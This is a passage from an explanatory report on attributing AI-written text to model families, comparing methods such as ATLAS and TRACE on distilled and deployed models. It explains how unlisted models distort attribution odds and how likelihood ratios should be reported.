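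TRACE rejected all the books by ten human authors, but the books came from Project Gutenberg, so the result may not hold for contemporary novelists. TRACE also needs about 10,000 tokens to reach full accuracy, more than many of StoryScope's stories contain.

### ATLAS on distilled and deployed models

ATLAS adapts a separate copy of one language model to each candidate family and compares how well the copies predict a text. It can use the original model as a baseline and reject every family if no adapted copy predicts the text better than the original does.

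Ko and colleagues trained a version on GPT, Claude and Gemini only. For each text, they took the average log-probability per token under the model adapted to each family and subtracted the unadapted model's average. They then expressed each difference in standard deviations from its average on Mistral and Llama texts, so a family scored high only if its model fit the text better than it usually fits unrelated models' writing. They attributed the text to the family with the highest score.

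The first test covered six public models whose makers say which family's outputs were used in training. The table also includes two models with no reported distillation from the three families and seven widely used models whose training is not public. The attributed shares include rejected texts.

| Model | GPT | Claude | Gemini | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, taught by GPT | 93.6% | 5.3% | 1.1% | 10.6% |
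| Llama-3.1-8B, taught by GPT | 87.3% | 11.9% | 0.8% | 30.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B, taught by Claude | 5.8% | 92.9% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, taught by Claude | 23.0% | 76.4% | 0.6% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3-30B, taught by Gemini | 13.4% | 10.6% | 76.0% | 0.6% |
| Qwen3-8B, taught by Gemini | 30.6% | 6.1% | 63.3% | 1.5% |
| Falcon3-7B | 40.6% | 23.2% | 36.2% | 68.2% |
| Granite-3.0-8B | 37.7% | 18.7% | 43.7% | 74.6% |
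| MiniMax-M2.7 Turbo | 6.2% | 93.8% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 56.4% | 43.6% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 14.8% | 85.2% | 0.0% | 0.1% |
| GLM 5.1 | 31.5% | 63.6% | 4.9% | 0.2% |
| GLM 5.2 | 15.2% | 84.7% | 0.1% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 41.5% | 27.8% | 30.6% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 90.6% | 9.3% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

For each of the six distilled models, the method attributed between 63.3% and 93.6% of the texts to the true teacher's family. The two models distilled from GPT started from different base models, so the method was detecting more than the base model's style.

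The rejection test mostly failed to spot unlisted models. It rejected about 70% of the texts from Falcon and Granite but at most 0.4% of those from each of the seven widely used models, none of which belongs to the three families. The baseline, a 2024 model without chat training, may be too easy to beat, because learning to predict any recent chatbot's prose might improve predictions for the others too.

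### Resemblance and distillation

Ko and colleagues call the results for the seven models exploratory and do not assume that any of the models was distilled. Distillation could explain why they resemble the three families. Desai and colleagues cite Anthropic, which reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax ran distillation attacks on Claude and later also named Zhipu (the maker of GLM) and Alibaba. But the companies may instead have used similar training data or bought it from the same suppliers, as Rudnicka and Juzek suggested. The classifier may also attribute newer models' texts to Claude because the Claude version it was trained on is more recent, as may have happened with Gemini's texts, but that can't explain why DeepSeek-V4-Pro resembles GPT.

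The short candidate list also affects attribution. ATLAS attributed 85.2% of Kimi-K2.6's texts to Claude when it could choose only among GPT, Claude and Gemini. Claude Fable 5.2, which was not given a list, correctly named Moonshot for 77.3% of the K2.6 texts in its test. The two tests used different texts, but K2.6 evidently has habits of its own that attribution limited to those three families cannot reflect.

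Removing the list does not solve the problem either. In Desai and colleagues' test, Fable 5.2 identified the right company for 35% of texts from the eight companies other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, while GPT-6.1 Sol did so for 0.2%. When the chatbots attributed texts from open models to Claude, their explanations usually cited few of Claude's distinctive traits, which suggests that they were defaulting to a well-known name. Texts from GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 were exceptions.

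SCOUT's developers warn that similar outputs are not conclusive evidence of how a model was trained. Further training can also erase the traces, so their absence does not prove a company innocent. A stronger test compares the suspect with models whose training history is known. Chen and Du (2026), in *Poster*, trained some comparison models on a teacher's reasoning and others only on reference answers. They measured how well each predicted the teacher's outputs and used the results to calculate a p-value for the suspect. With one small teacher and small suspect models, the test detected every distilled model at a significance level of 0.02. *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026) uses the related fact that a model usually predicts the texts it trained on better than other texts. Both approaches test the suspect model itself, so they cannot be run on a manuscript alone.

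### How unlisted models change the odds

A very accurate classifier can be wrong about most of the texts it attributes to one family. Suppose that a publisher receives 10,000 AI-written texts. Five listed families each wrote 14% of them, and the classifier recognises each family 95% of the time, with its errors spread evenly over the other four. Unlisted models wrote the remaining 30%, and the classifier labels 80% of those "Claude". It would then label 3,800 texts "Claude", and 2,470 of those labels would be wrong. These numbers are invented, but a few popular models that write like Kimi K3 could produce a similar result.

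| True source | Texts | Labelled "Claude" |
|---|---|---|
| Claude | 1,400 | 1,330 |
| The four other listed families | 5,600 | 70 |
| Unlisted models | 3,000 | 2,400 |
| Total | 10,000 | 3,800 |

Only 1,330 of the 3,800 texts labelled "Claude" are Claude's, or 35%. A test without unlisted models would have put the figure at 95%.

A rejection test helps if it works on the unlisted models that people use. If it rejected 70% of the unlisted texts, as ATLAS's test did for Falcon and Granite, and 10% of the listed ones, the share would rise to 60%. If it rejected only 0.4% of the unlisted texts, as ATLAS's test did for the widely used models, the share would stay at 35% even if it never rejected a listed text.

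### Reporting an attribution

A report on a single text should let the reader see how the answer could be wrong. It should state:

- **The candidates**, and whether the method could answer "none of these".
- **The versions** of each family in the training data, with their release dates.
- **The error rates on comparable texts**, meaning texts of similar genre, length and degree of editing. These should include texts from newer versions and from models that the analyst deliberately left off the list.
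- **The likelihood ratio**, which measures how strongly the result favours one explanation over another.

For a "Claude" label, the likelihood ratio is

LR = p(label "Claude" if Claude wrote the text) ÷ p(label "Claude" if another source wrote it)

In the example, the first probability is 0.95. If the only alternatives are the four other listed families, the second probability is 0.0125 and the ratio is 76. If unlisted models are also possible, the second probability is 2,470 ÷ 8,600, or 0.29, and the ratio is 3.3. The report must therefore list the alternatives the ratio covers. The example also leaves out the possibility of a human author.

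The ratio multiplies the odds from the other evidence. If a publisher's correspondence with an editor already implies a 50% chance that Claude wrote the text, a ratio of 3.3 raises the probability to 77%, and a ratio of 76 raises it to 99%. The analyst should report the ratio and leave the starting odds to the publisher, who knows the rest of the case.

Small tests also limit the likelihood ratio the analyst can claim. If the classifier labels none of 100 comparable texts from other sources as "Claude", its true error rate on such texts could still be about 3%, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. With a recall of 95%, the analyst could then defend a ratio of at most about 32, however high the softmax probability for the manuscript was.
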